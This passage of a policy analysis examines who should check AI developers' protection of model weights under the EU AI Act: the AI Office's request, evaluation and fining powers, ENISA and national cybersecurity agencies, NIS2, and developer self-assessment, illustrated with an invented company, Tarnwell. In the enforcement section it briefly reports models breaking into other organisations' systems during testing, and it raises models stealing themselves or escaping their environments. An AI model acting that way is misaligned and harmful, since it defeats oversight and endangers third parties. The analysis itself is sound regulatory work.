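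The scientific panel can also prompt the AI Office to act. Under Article 90, it may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Future of Life Institute notes that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, and that the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Alerts are better suited to concerns about what a model can do than to problems like a badly configured server, which the panel has no obvious way to discover. The panel can, however, ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

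### Requests for information

The first formal power is to send a provider a letter with legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The additional information is more valuable for security, because a Model Report describes defences in general terms, while the AI Office can also ask for the register of weight copies, the last red-teaming report or the list of people who lost access at the last review.

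Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information". This heading is slightly confusing because the Act distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision for certain AI systems, but not for models. A law-firm article on Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about one of those systems, although it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the regulator. Requests about models fall under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with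 them, so a model provider that took "simple" to mean "optional" could be fined. In practice, the Commission may not fine a provider immediately. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can respond to silence with a second request, and the company faces a fine if it ignores that one too.

### Evaluations and access to the servers

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

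Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, and through further technical means "including source code". The European Commission's more detailed procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allow it to demand access to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. Access can extend to every level that the provider's own employees have, and the provider must remove obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation.

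An expert with that kind of access could look up which accounts can read the weights, check that the encryption keys are where the Model Report places them, or copy a file to see whether it triggers an alert. It is less clear that the Commission may use its power in this way. The implementing regulation deals with access to a *model*, and it cannot give the Commission more power than Article 92 does. A provider could argue that evaluating a model means testing its behaviour. But Article 92 allows evaluations to assess compliance with "obligations under this Regulation", and one of those obligations is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The second reading seems better, because an evaluation confined to the model's behaviour could never establish whether a provider meets the cybersecurity duty. It is still only an interpretation, and the implementing regulation has been in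 force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The articles on models do not provide for inspections of premises such as data centres.

The Commission's access also creates a security risk. It can require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission's evaluators do, to the extent that the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. An account that can read the weights without leaving a trace would be useful to a spy. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, named "Safeguarding model integrity and security" as one of three areas in which the draft rules needed improvement. Under the final rules, the Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, the expert must maintain it throughout the appointment, and the Commission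 can end the appointment if they do not.

The rules on independence may be especially awkward for security work, because the people who know most about defending model weights may well have been paid by an AI developer recently. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contracts with the company under evaluation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has such ties. Providers may object to an expert in writing. The Commission normally recruits through an open call and can keep a standing list, but it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

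### Corrective measures, and an omission in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may ask a provider to do:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first item covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but not Article 55. Read literally, it lets the Commission tell a provider to fix its paperwork but not to improve its encryption. The Commission would first have to carry out an evaluation and find a serious concern, or go straight to restricting the model. The Future of Life Institute summarises the first item as a power to make providers comply with "their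 obligations", which is broader than the text.

The omission matters less than it might, because the Commission can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55. The threat of a fine also gives a provider of a systemic-risk model a strong reason to offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission may then make those commitments binding by decision and close the matter.

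Withdrawal is an odd remedy for poor security because it stops sales in the EU but leaves the weights on the same servers with the same weaknesses, and any thief who already has a copy keeps it. The threat of losing the EU market may still persuade a company to spend money on its defences, which is probably the main way this power helps security.

The Commission can act faster through interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It may order them by decision before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the Act. This covers any infringement, including one of Article 55, so the omission in Article 93 does not matter here. But the power comes from the implementing regulation, not from Articles 91 to 93 or 101, and a provider that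 lost access to the EU market this way might well ask a court whether the Commission could create the power in that regulation.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests, evaluations and measures as a sequence of escalating powers. The AI Office will normally use them in that order, but the Act only partly requires it. An evaluation to assess compliance has to follow an insufficient answer to a request, and a demand to reduce risks has to follow an evaluation. A fine for inadequate security requires neither an evaluation nor a demand to reduce risks.

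### The provider's rights, and the time proceedings take

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it.

In proceedings for a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider may then see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance may read the whole file unredacted, on condition that they keep its contents from the provider. This could be delicate in a security case, since the file might contain another firm's description of its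 data centres. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold such a document if disclosing it would harm the firm that supplied it more than withholding it would harm the provider's defence.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period restarts with each request for information, demand for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings, up to a total of ten years plus any time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision. For continuing conduct, the period starts only when the conduct stops. That helps the Commission in cybersecurity cases, because companies sometimes discover a theft long after it happened, and weak protection would normally count as continuing until it is fixed.

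### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover in the previous year | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
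| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The rule is harsher on small companies than it looks, because a provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 per cent of that. It is milder on fast-growing companies, because a developer whose turnover has tripled since last year faces a maximum fine of 1 per cent of its current turnover.

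Some press reports have given a much higher limit. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (31 July 2026) put fines under the Act at between 1.5 and 7 per cent of turnover, depending on the violation. A chart in the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* assigns the 7 per cent limit to prohibited AI practices under Article 99 and gives a limit of 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models under Article 101. The chart also puts the lowest tier at 1 per cent, not 1.5. A company that neglects the security of its model therefore risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. It would face the higher limit only if it also did something the Act bans, such as selling a prohibited kind of AI system.

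The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. It sets the amount by considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

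### The powers applied to Tarnwell

Tarnwell, the invented company that lost a copy of its weights in June 2027, sends the AI Office its first report on 15 June. The AI Office then uses Article 91 to request the logs around the copying alert, the register of weight copies and the latest report from the company's hired testers. Tarnwell sends everything but the testers' report, citing a confidentiality agreement. That answer is incomplete, so the company could already be fined.

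The AI Office finds the information insufficient and consults the Board. The Commission then issues a decision requiring access to the servers that hold the model. A cloud company owns the servers, and the decision does not apply to it. Tarnwell still has to arrange the access because, as the model's provider, it must make sure that no technical or other constraints hinder the evaluators. The appointed expert finds that the temporary keys, which were supposed to expire within an hour, worked for a week.

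The model is good at finding software flaws and a criminal group may now have it, so the Commission has grounds for a serious concern and can ask for mitigation. Tarnwell offers to shorten the life of its keys and to allow outside tests twice a year, and the Commission makes both promises binding. If the Commission also wants to fine Tarnwell, it has to open proceedings, send preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The fine could be up to €60 million, based on Tarnwell's turnover of €2 billion.

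### The first requests, from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first real requests three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August 2026. The Mondaq article gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

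Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to be sure the developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the main question was how they prevent humans, or AI, from stealing the model. This is almost the same as the duty in Article 55(1)(d), but she added the possibility that the thief might be the model itself or another AI system. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

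The Commission did not name the recipients of the security questions or say how many there were. Virkkunen said they included some developers of "the most advanced" models. She said others had received no questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

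The figure of more than 30 companies in several accounts refers to copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq report that the Commission sent over 30 firms a separate set of questions about copyright and training data, and that many of these firms had not published the required summary of their data. Mätzler describes the letters a little differently, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. The two accounts are compatible if some companies received both sets. Either way, the AI Office is probably examining the security of far fewer companies.

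By October the Commission was asking at least two companies about particular events. In July, Commission officials had said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and that the Commission might "follow up more formally". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this independently, and it is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or new ones. It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing.

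In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. She did not name anyone. On 9 October she had told the scientific panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

These reports describe only requests. None mentions an evaluation under Article 92, a requested measure or a fine. When Mätzler wrote about the requests on 2 December, he was still drawing lessons for providers from the August letters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes complaints within the EU about the speed and staffing of enforcement.

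### What an answer can prove

The most serious objection to relying on these powers is that a request for information gives the AI Office a company's account of its security without testing the security itself. For example, the AI Office may ask whether a signatory would notice someone copying its weights. The signatory replies that all its storage systems raise an alert, and attaches the policy that requires this. The reply may be honest but wrong, because one team set up a storage system two years ago and never connected it to the alerts. Neither the people who wrote the reply nor the AI Office knows about that system, but an intruder might find it in an afternoon.

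Fines for misleading answers discourage lies, and a company that answered without checking may be guilty of negligence. But the Commission probably can't punish a company that checked with reasonable care and missed a security flaw, even though the flaw is still there.

Article 92 makes the problem worse because it lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance only where the information from a request is insufficient. A detailed, confident reply that is wrong may be less likely to meet this condition than a vague or evasive one, so a company with poor security that answers confidently could be harder to examine than one that admits its doubts. However, the AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, regardless of how the company answered. It would have to explain why the risk was serious enough to justify the intrusion, but this should not be hard for a model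 whose theft could endanger many people.

In reply, the Commission can point to how it has used its powers so far. If Euronews is right, the AI Office read what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and decided that it was not good enough. Its dialogues also let it ask follow-up questions of the people who run the systems, and several such questions will usually expose a vague policy. It doesn't have to take a written answer on trust either, because it can demand access to the weights and servers and send an expert to inspect them.

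The last of these is the best reply, but it depends on a power that the AI Office has not publicly used, and on courts accepting that the evaluation of a model covers the company's servers. If a court disagreed, an expert could still test the model through an API, but could not check whether someone could steal it.

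## The view that ENISA and national cybersecurity authorities should do the checking

Experts the Commission sends to inspect a developer's servers have to be able to judge how well protected those servers are. Cybersecurity agencies employ people who do this, so another view is that these agencies should do the checking, though few people have argued for this in print. Many politicians want a stronger ENISA because of AI, but mostly to help Europe withstand attacks that use AI models. They rarely ask whether the companies that make those models protect the weights well enough.

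### What its nearest supporters ask for

Calls for a stronger ENISA increased after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In early May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen. According to InfoCom's *Ευρωβουλευτές ζητούν ευρωπαϊκό σχέδιο απέναντι σε AI hacking κινδύνους* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, they asked for ENISA to get access to Mythos and similar models so it could examine the risks of their use. The signatories included Markéta Gregorová, who leads Parliament's work on revising ENISA's founding law.

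Another was Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal and former senior government cybersecurity official. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) reports that on 19 May he called for ENISA to become a "task force dedicated to AI cybersecurity" and for a certification system for AI-related security tools. Virkkunen replied that existing and pending EU laws were sufficient if governments implemented them fully. The demands his political group, Renew Europe, published in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (2026) are about Europe's own defences and a European language model.

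ENISA has been cautious. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that ENISA's director of operations, Hans de Vries, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that legislators might build the lessons of Mythos into the laws under review, and that ENISA was determined to contribute. A senior Commission official acknowledged that the revision of ENISA's law could reveal gaps, including some related to AI. The article does not report either of them proposing that ENISA check developers.

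Some who share the worry about Mythos would strengthen the AI Office instead. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) recommends that the Commission copy the pay and hiring methods of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He proposes no role for ENISA or the national agencies in the checking.

### The argument for giving them the job

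The case for giving cybersecurity agencies a checking role is that they have information, most of it secret, that is needed to judge whether a signatory of the Code "expects" the right attackers. Tarnwell, the invented company, expects criminal gangs with about €5 million but does not claim it could stop a major state. A national agency that had just spent a month removing a foreign intelligence service from the network of Tarnwell's chip supplier would know that this expectation was too optimistic, while the AI Office might have only Tarnwell's word.

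The agencies also have experience of inspections. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important organisations, lets national authorities visit power companies, hospitals and cloud providers, order audits and scan their networks for weaknesses. Someone who has inspected fifty companies knows where to look for the systems that a written policy leaves out. AI Office specialists get little practice in this from testing what models can do.

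This is a good argument for involving the agencies but a weaker one for putting them in charge, because "adequate" protection also depends on how dangerous the model would be if stolen, and judging that requires people who understand AI models.

### What ENISA may do today

The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, sets out ENISA's tasks, which include advice, certification, training, exercises and support for national incident-response teams. The Act does not let ENISA enter a building, impose a fine or order a company to answer questions.

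Article 67 of the AI Act gives ENISA a permanent seat on the advisory forum, alongside the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the three European standards bodies. The other members come from industry, small companies, civil society and universities. The forum gives the Commission and the Board technical expertise and can write opinions when they ask. ENISA could use its seat to argue for a strict reading of "adequate". But membership does not entitle it to see a Model Report, so it could not use the forum to check whether a particular company meets that standard.

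ENISA's published work on AI fits this supporting role. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025), a body of outside experts, described the agency's role as providing guidance, best practice and training, and building skills. ENISA's July paper on frontier AI (2026) is mainly about how quickly organisations must fix software flaws now that models find them faster.

The Commission gave the agency more AI work that same month. Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform where European organisations can test how well AI models perform tasks such as detecting attacks. The plan states that this platform is "not aimed" at checking whether models comply with the AI Act. A separate evaluation centre, due in 2027, will support the AI Office by testing models' abilities and safeguards.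 ENISA will also help write guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities, and it obtained access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). None of this work covers how developers store their models' weights.

No provision of the Cybersecurity Act or the AI Act lets ENISA inspect an AI developer. However, the Commission could appoint ENISA staff as experts for an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, though the article does not mention agencies. They would work under the Commission's powers, and the Commission would decide what to do with their findings.

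### What the proposed revision would add

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2019 Act. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) explains that later laws have given ENISA more and more tasks without a full review of its responsibilities and resources. The new version would have ENISA:

- warn national incident-response teams early about serious attacks, and offer the same service to companies in critical sectors
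- build up collections of verified threat intelligence with the national teams, Europol and others
- run a helpdesk for important organisations hit by ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until it pays.

The clause closest to Article 55 is in the proposal's Article 5. If the Commission asks, ENISA would provide expertise and analysis on cybersecurity to inform the "monitoring of the implementation of Union legislation". The AI Act is Union legislation, so the AI Office could use this clause to get help reading the security part of Model Reports. The clause would not give ENISA any power over the companies that wrote them. ENISA could also review a major incident at the Commission's request, but only with the approval of the member state concerned. The proposal's articles on policy support, operational cooperation and incident response would not let ENISA inspect a developer.

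The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* page estimates ENISA's budget at €341 million over seven years, or about €49 million a year, which would have to cover all of the agency's work. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in EU lawmaking, wants new tasks to come with specialist staff and a mandatory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

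Member states want ENISA to be expert and useful, but they are wary of giving it operational work. MLex's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp must boost ENISA's expertise role, member states say* (2025) reports that 19 of them called in October 2025 for a more focused mandate that avoids overlaps with other agencies. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) shows that governments broadly supported the proposal in May but asked for clarification of the early warnings and the helpdesk. Several questioned the plan for each state to lend ENISA two experts, 54 in total. Several also asked the Council's lawyers to check the legal basis. Governments that have doubts about a helpdesk would probably have more doubts about sending ENISA inspectors into data centres.

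Parliament may instead push for a larger operational role for ENISA and stronger certification. *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026) reports that Gregorová, the lead lawmaker on the overhaul, favoured both in August 2026.

### Certification as a way in

Certification is the most promising route to a real check by cybersecurity agencies, because a company would ask for it. Under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, ENISA drafts a scheme, the Commission adopts it, and approved bodies then test products against it. At the highest assurance level, a national certification authority, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, issues the certificate itself or controls how others issue it. The authority may also audit certificate holders and access their premises.

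The EU has adopted only one cybersecurity certification scheme. It covers technology products, including smart cards and certain secure hardware devices, so it could cover a tamper-resistant box like the one that holds Tarnwell's encryption keys, but not Tarnwell's handling of the weights. Seven member states have called for a fundamental reset, complaining that the Cybersecurity Act produced one scheme in six years, according to MLex's *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say*.

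The proposed revision would allow schemes for the "cyber posture" of an entire organisation, meaning how well the organisation meets a set of security requirements. The Commission intends to start with organisations covered by NIS2. A later scheme could in principle set requirements for companies that hold the weights of advanced models, and an assessor would examine their access lists, keys and monitoring.

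Certification would remain voluntary, and at the lowest level a company could assess itself. Under the proposal, an assurance level reflects how thoroughly the organisation was evaluated and does not itself measure its security. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so far as the certificate covers them. Article 55 has no equivalent presumption, so a developer could offer its certificate to the AI Office as evidence, and the AI Office could decide how much weight to give it.

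A scheme for protecting one generation of models would also arrive several generations late. ENISA expects openly downloadable models to be about as capable as today's frontier models within 9 to 12 months. A scheme for companies would stay useful longer, because a register of weight copies or a rule on who holds the keys still applies when the model changes, though its list of likely attackers would need frequent revision.

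### The national agencies and their place under the AI Act

National agencies have worked on AI security for several years, mostly by publishing advice. The BSI issued criteria for auditing AI cloud services in 2021, and ANSSI published recommendations for securing generative AI systems in 2024. Both endorsed the international *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of 2023, which include advice on protecting models from theft. ANSSI also takes part in INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, set up in 2025. This work gives the agencies some familiarity with AI security, but writing guides does not show that they can judge a particular company's defences.

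Few cybersecurity agencies have a leading role under the AI Act. Italy is an exception, since its September 2025 AI law made the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, a market surveillance authority. Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as its lead authority. Under France's 2025 plan, the cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, would give technical support to other regulators.

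Even ACN cannot bring a case under Article 55. As a market surveillance authority, it can ask the Commission to use its powers, which makes it better placed than the BSI or ANSSI.

### Whether NIS2 reaches AI developers

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, listed in the European Commission's action plan, including energy, health, digital infrastructure and research. AI development is not a sector of its own. However, digital infrastructure includes cloud computing and data centres, so the directive will normally apply to a company that hosts a developer's model weights in the EU.

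NIS2 also covers AI developers that sell cloud services, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Their European headquarters are in Ireland and Luxembourg, so those countries' supervisors probably have the most important NIS2 powers over them.

It is less clear whether NIS2 covers a developer that only sells access to its model. The directive defines a cloud service broadly as remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shareable computing resources, and its recitals include software provided over the internet. Selling access to a model through an interface arguably fits this definition. Developers could reply that their customers buy answers from a model and never administer computing resources. The broad reading seems at least as good, since most software sold online also hides the machines it runs on. A developer might also count as a "research organisation", a category that includes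 bodies whose main goal is applied research for commercial use, though this fits a small laboratory better than a company with millions of paying customers.

A large cloud provider counts as an "essential entity", so authorities can inspect it without waiting for evidence of a breach. Member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Tarnwell, with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €40 million, compared with €60 million under the AI Act.

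Under Article 26 of NIS2, one member state has jurisdiction over each cloud provider, regardless of where the provider's servers are. This is normally the state where the provider mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, jurisdiction belongs to the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that cannot be determined, where it has the establishment with the most employees. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there.

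### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act does

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. If a developer sells a phone app that cannot work without the developer's servers, the Act can also cover the processing on those servers. A service that people use only through a website is normally outside the Act.

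At the committee debate on 6 May, the Commission's Despina Spanou said that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would give AI systems with systemic risks and AI-enabled products a high level of cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act adds little protection for model weights. Its purpose is to make products safe for their users, and an app can work safely on customers' phones while a criminal group runs a stolen copy of the model behind it. The Act also does not cover weights that are not part of a product.

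### Who hears about a theft at Tarnwell

Suppose Tarnwell is an American company that makes its security decisions in California and has its only European office in Dublin. The copy that someone moved to an unknown machine on Thursday 10 June 2027 came from servers in Frankfurt. Those servers belong to a cloud company that runs its European security from Amsterdam. Both companies learn of the theft that afternoon. If the reporting rules of 2026 still apply, the deadlines are as follows.

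| Law | Who reports | Who receives the report | Latest dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, through the Code | Tarnwell | AI Office, and national competent authorities where applicable | First report 15 June |
| NIS2 | The cloud company, if the theft compromised its service | Dutch authorities | Warning 11 June, notification 13 June, final report 13 July |
| NIS2 | Tarnwell, if it counts as a cloud provider | Irish authorities | Same dates |
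| Cyber Resilience Act | Tarnwell, if the theft affects the security of its app | Irish incident-response team and ENISA | Same dates |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Tarnwell, if the thief took personal data and people are at risk | Irish Data Protection Commission | 13 June |

Four of the five rows depend on conditions that may not be clear on the first day. If the thief logged in with a Tarnwell engineer's password, the cloud company could say that its service worked properly and that it has nothing to report. If Tarnwell counts as a cloud provider, its case is easier to decide, because the detailed EU rules treat the theft of a provider's trade secrets as a significant incident. The only certain report is the one to the AI Office under the AI Act, and it has the longest first deadline.

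A separate Commission proposal would have ENISA build a single entry point where companies could file reports under several laws. That would save Tarnwell some paperwork after a theft and might help ENISA see that several reports concern the same theft, but it would not by itself make ENISA an investigator.

### Who could investigate it

The Dutch authority could inspect the cloud company and demand evidence. The BSI does not supervise that company, even though the servers are in Germany. The Dutch authority could still ask the BSI for help with an inspection in Frankfurt. The Irish authorities could investigate Tarnwell's security under NIS2 only if Tarnwell falls within the directive. ENISA could give technical help if a member state asked for it. German police could investigate the crime, and Tarnwell would probably call the FBI as well.

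Only the Commission could decide whether Tarnwell had breached Article 55. It might have to do so without the best evidence, because NIS2, which is older than the AI Act, does not require the Dutch authority to send its findings to the AI Office. If the Dutch authority discovered that a technician had been able to copy temporary keys for a year, the AI Office could ask Tarnwell about it, but would first need a reason to ask.

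If the thief instead copies the weights from Tarnwell's own computers in California, the cloud company has nothing to report, and the Dutch and German authorities have nothing to inspect. The duty in Article 55 still applies because Tarnwell sells the model in the EU. This gap is a serious weakness of relying on NIS2, since American developers may keep many copies of their weights outside Europe.

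### Objections to the agencies, and the replies

The first obstacle is that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Legislators restated this in July 2026, so letting the BSI or ENISA enforce Article 55 would reverse a decision they had only just confirmed. Supporters can reply that the agencies could collect the evidence and leave the AI Office to judge it. Even then, agency staff appointed under Article 92 would face the same uncertainty as any other expert about whether evaluating a *model* includes inspecting the company's servers.

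The 27 member states are also not equally prepared. In July 2026 the Commission was still calling on governments to urgently transpose and implement NIS2, although the transposition deadline had passed in October 2024. Giving each company one national supervisor spares developers 27 sets of demands, but it puts much of the work on a few countries with many corporate headquarters. Ireland has faced years of complaints that it enforced data protection law too slowly against companies based there. States can ask each other for help and ENISA can share methods between them. This should reduce the differences in skill, but it helps less when a supervisor is reluctant to act.

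The national security limit weakens the strongest part of the case for the agencies. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the proposed Cybersecurity Act repeats this. The AI Office therefore cannot demand the secret intelligence that would show whether Tarnwell underestimated its attackers. An agency could choose to share its conclusion without the source, for example by advising every developer of models at a certain level to expect attacks by states. But a fine based on intelligence that neither Tarnwell nor its lawyers could examine would be hard to defend in court, so secret intelligence is more useful for setting expectations in advance than for proving a breach.

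Developers may also fear that an agency that examines their defences will pass what it learns to spies. The risk varies by country. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre belongs to the country's intelligence service, and Sweden's cyber security centre has been part of its signals intelligence agency since 2024. France and Germany keep ANSSI and the BSI separate from their intelligence services, and ENISA has no intelligence service. An American company would more easily accept inspectors from the separate agencies, although any government might be tempted by a detailed description of a valuable model's defences. The Commission also has an interest, since it funds the development of a European frontier model.

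Developers' behaviour suggests that they may worry more about regulators than about spies. Kroet reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power, although the institute works with Britain's national security community. ENISA's lack of such power could likewise make companies more willing to show it their problems, and a power to inspect might make them less open. But companies can refuse voluntary access, and one that knows its weights are badly protected has the most reason to do so.

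## The view that developers and the reviewers they hire should do the checking

Developers already examine their own defences, and the largest also pay outsiders to audit or attack them. On this view, that work should remain the main check, with each company testing its own security, hiring reviewers when it needs them and reporting to the AI Office. The Code of Practice is closer to this arrangement than to inspections by Brussels or a cybersecurity agency.

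### The developers' arguments

One argument for this view is that developers already know things an inspector would need weeks to find out, such as which servers hold the weights, which team got an exception to the rules last spring, and roughly what the next model will be able to do. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it cited what it had learned from applying its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. It had revised the policy several times in nearly two years. The latest revision clarified which attackers its security standard covers, and Anthropic attributed this to a better understanding of the threats and of its models.

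Developers also argue that fixed rules go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, calls for rules flexible enough to adapt as the technology advances. In security, for example, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards described new limits on how fast data can leave the parts of its network that hold model weights. The company called the limits experimental and expected them eventually to be so tight that a thief could hardly finish copying a model before someone noticed. To set them up, it had to work out where its data was flowing, which also made it better at detecting intruders. A regulator that had drawn up a fixed list of measures two years earlier might well have left these limits out.

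The last argument is about secrecy. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warns that slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Google was writing about the Code and the Act in general, but the concern is stronger for security, since a regulator holding every developer's account of its defences would be an obvious target for spies.

Only some of this bears on who should do the checking. The need for flexibility is a reason to write rules loosely, as the Code does by allowing substitutes, but it doesn't rule out outside auditors, who can check a company against a standard that changes every year. The companies' complaints in 2025 were mostly about matters other than who does the checking. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called parts of the Act and the Code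 "profoundly detrimental to innovation", but it conceded that another part promotes safety, and it signed the safety chapter.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, but people who built a defence are badly placed to notice what they overlooked. Companies that set their own standard also decide what counts as a failure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, did not require its security standard to protect against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights. That may have been reasonable for the models of the time, but an auditor who held Anthropic to its own standard would have had no reason to object if such an employee could steal a model.

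Developers could add that nobody has a better reason to protect the weights than the company that paid to train them. This is only partly true, because if criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in the developer's security budget. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, especially if strict security slows its researchers while a rival catches up.

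### What the Code leaves to the developer

Under the first item in Appendix 4.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory needs outside validation of its security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The corresponding measure is regular independent reviews "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The signatory judges both conditions. The Code does not define inadequate expertise, which could mean having nobody who can run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) or nobody as good as the best outside testers. A weak security team may also not realise that it is weak.

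The rule for testing what models can do is much stricter. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to take part unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has searched early and found nobody suitable, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that doesn't use independent evaluators must justify this in its Model Report. If it couldn't find any, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

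| | Outside tests of the model | Outside reviews of the company's security |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Required, with two exceptions | Required only if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Reviewer's qualifications | Listed in the Code | Not specified |
| If nobody outside took part | The signatory must justify it in the Model Report | No specific duty to explain |

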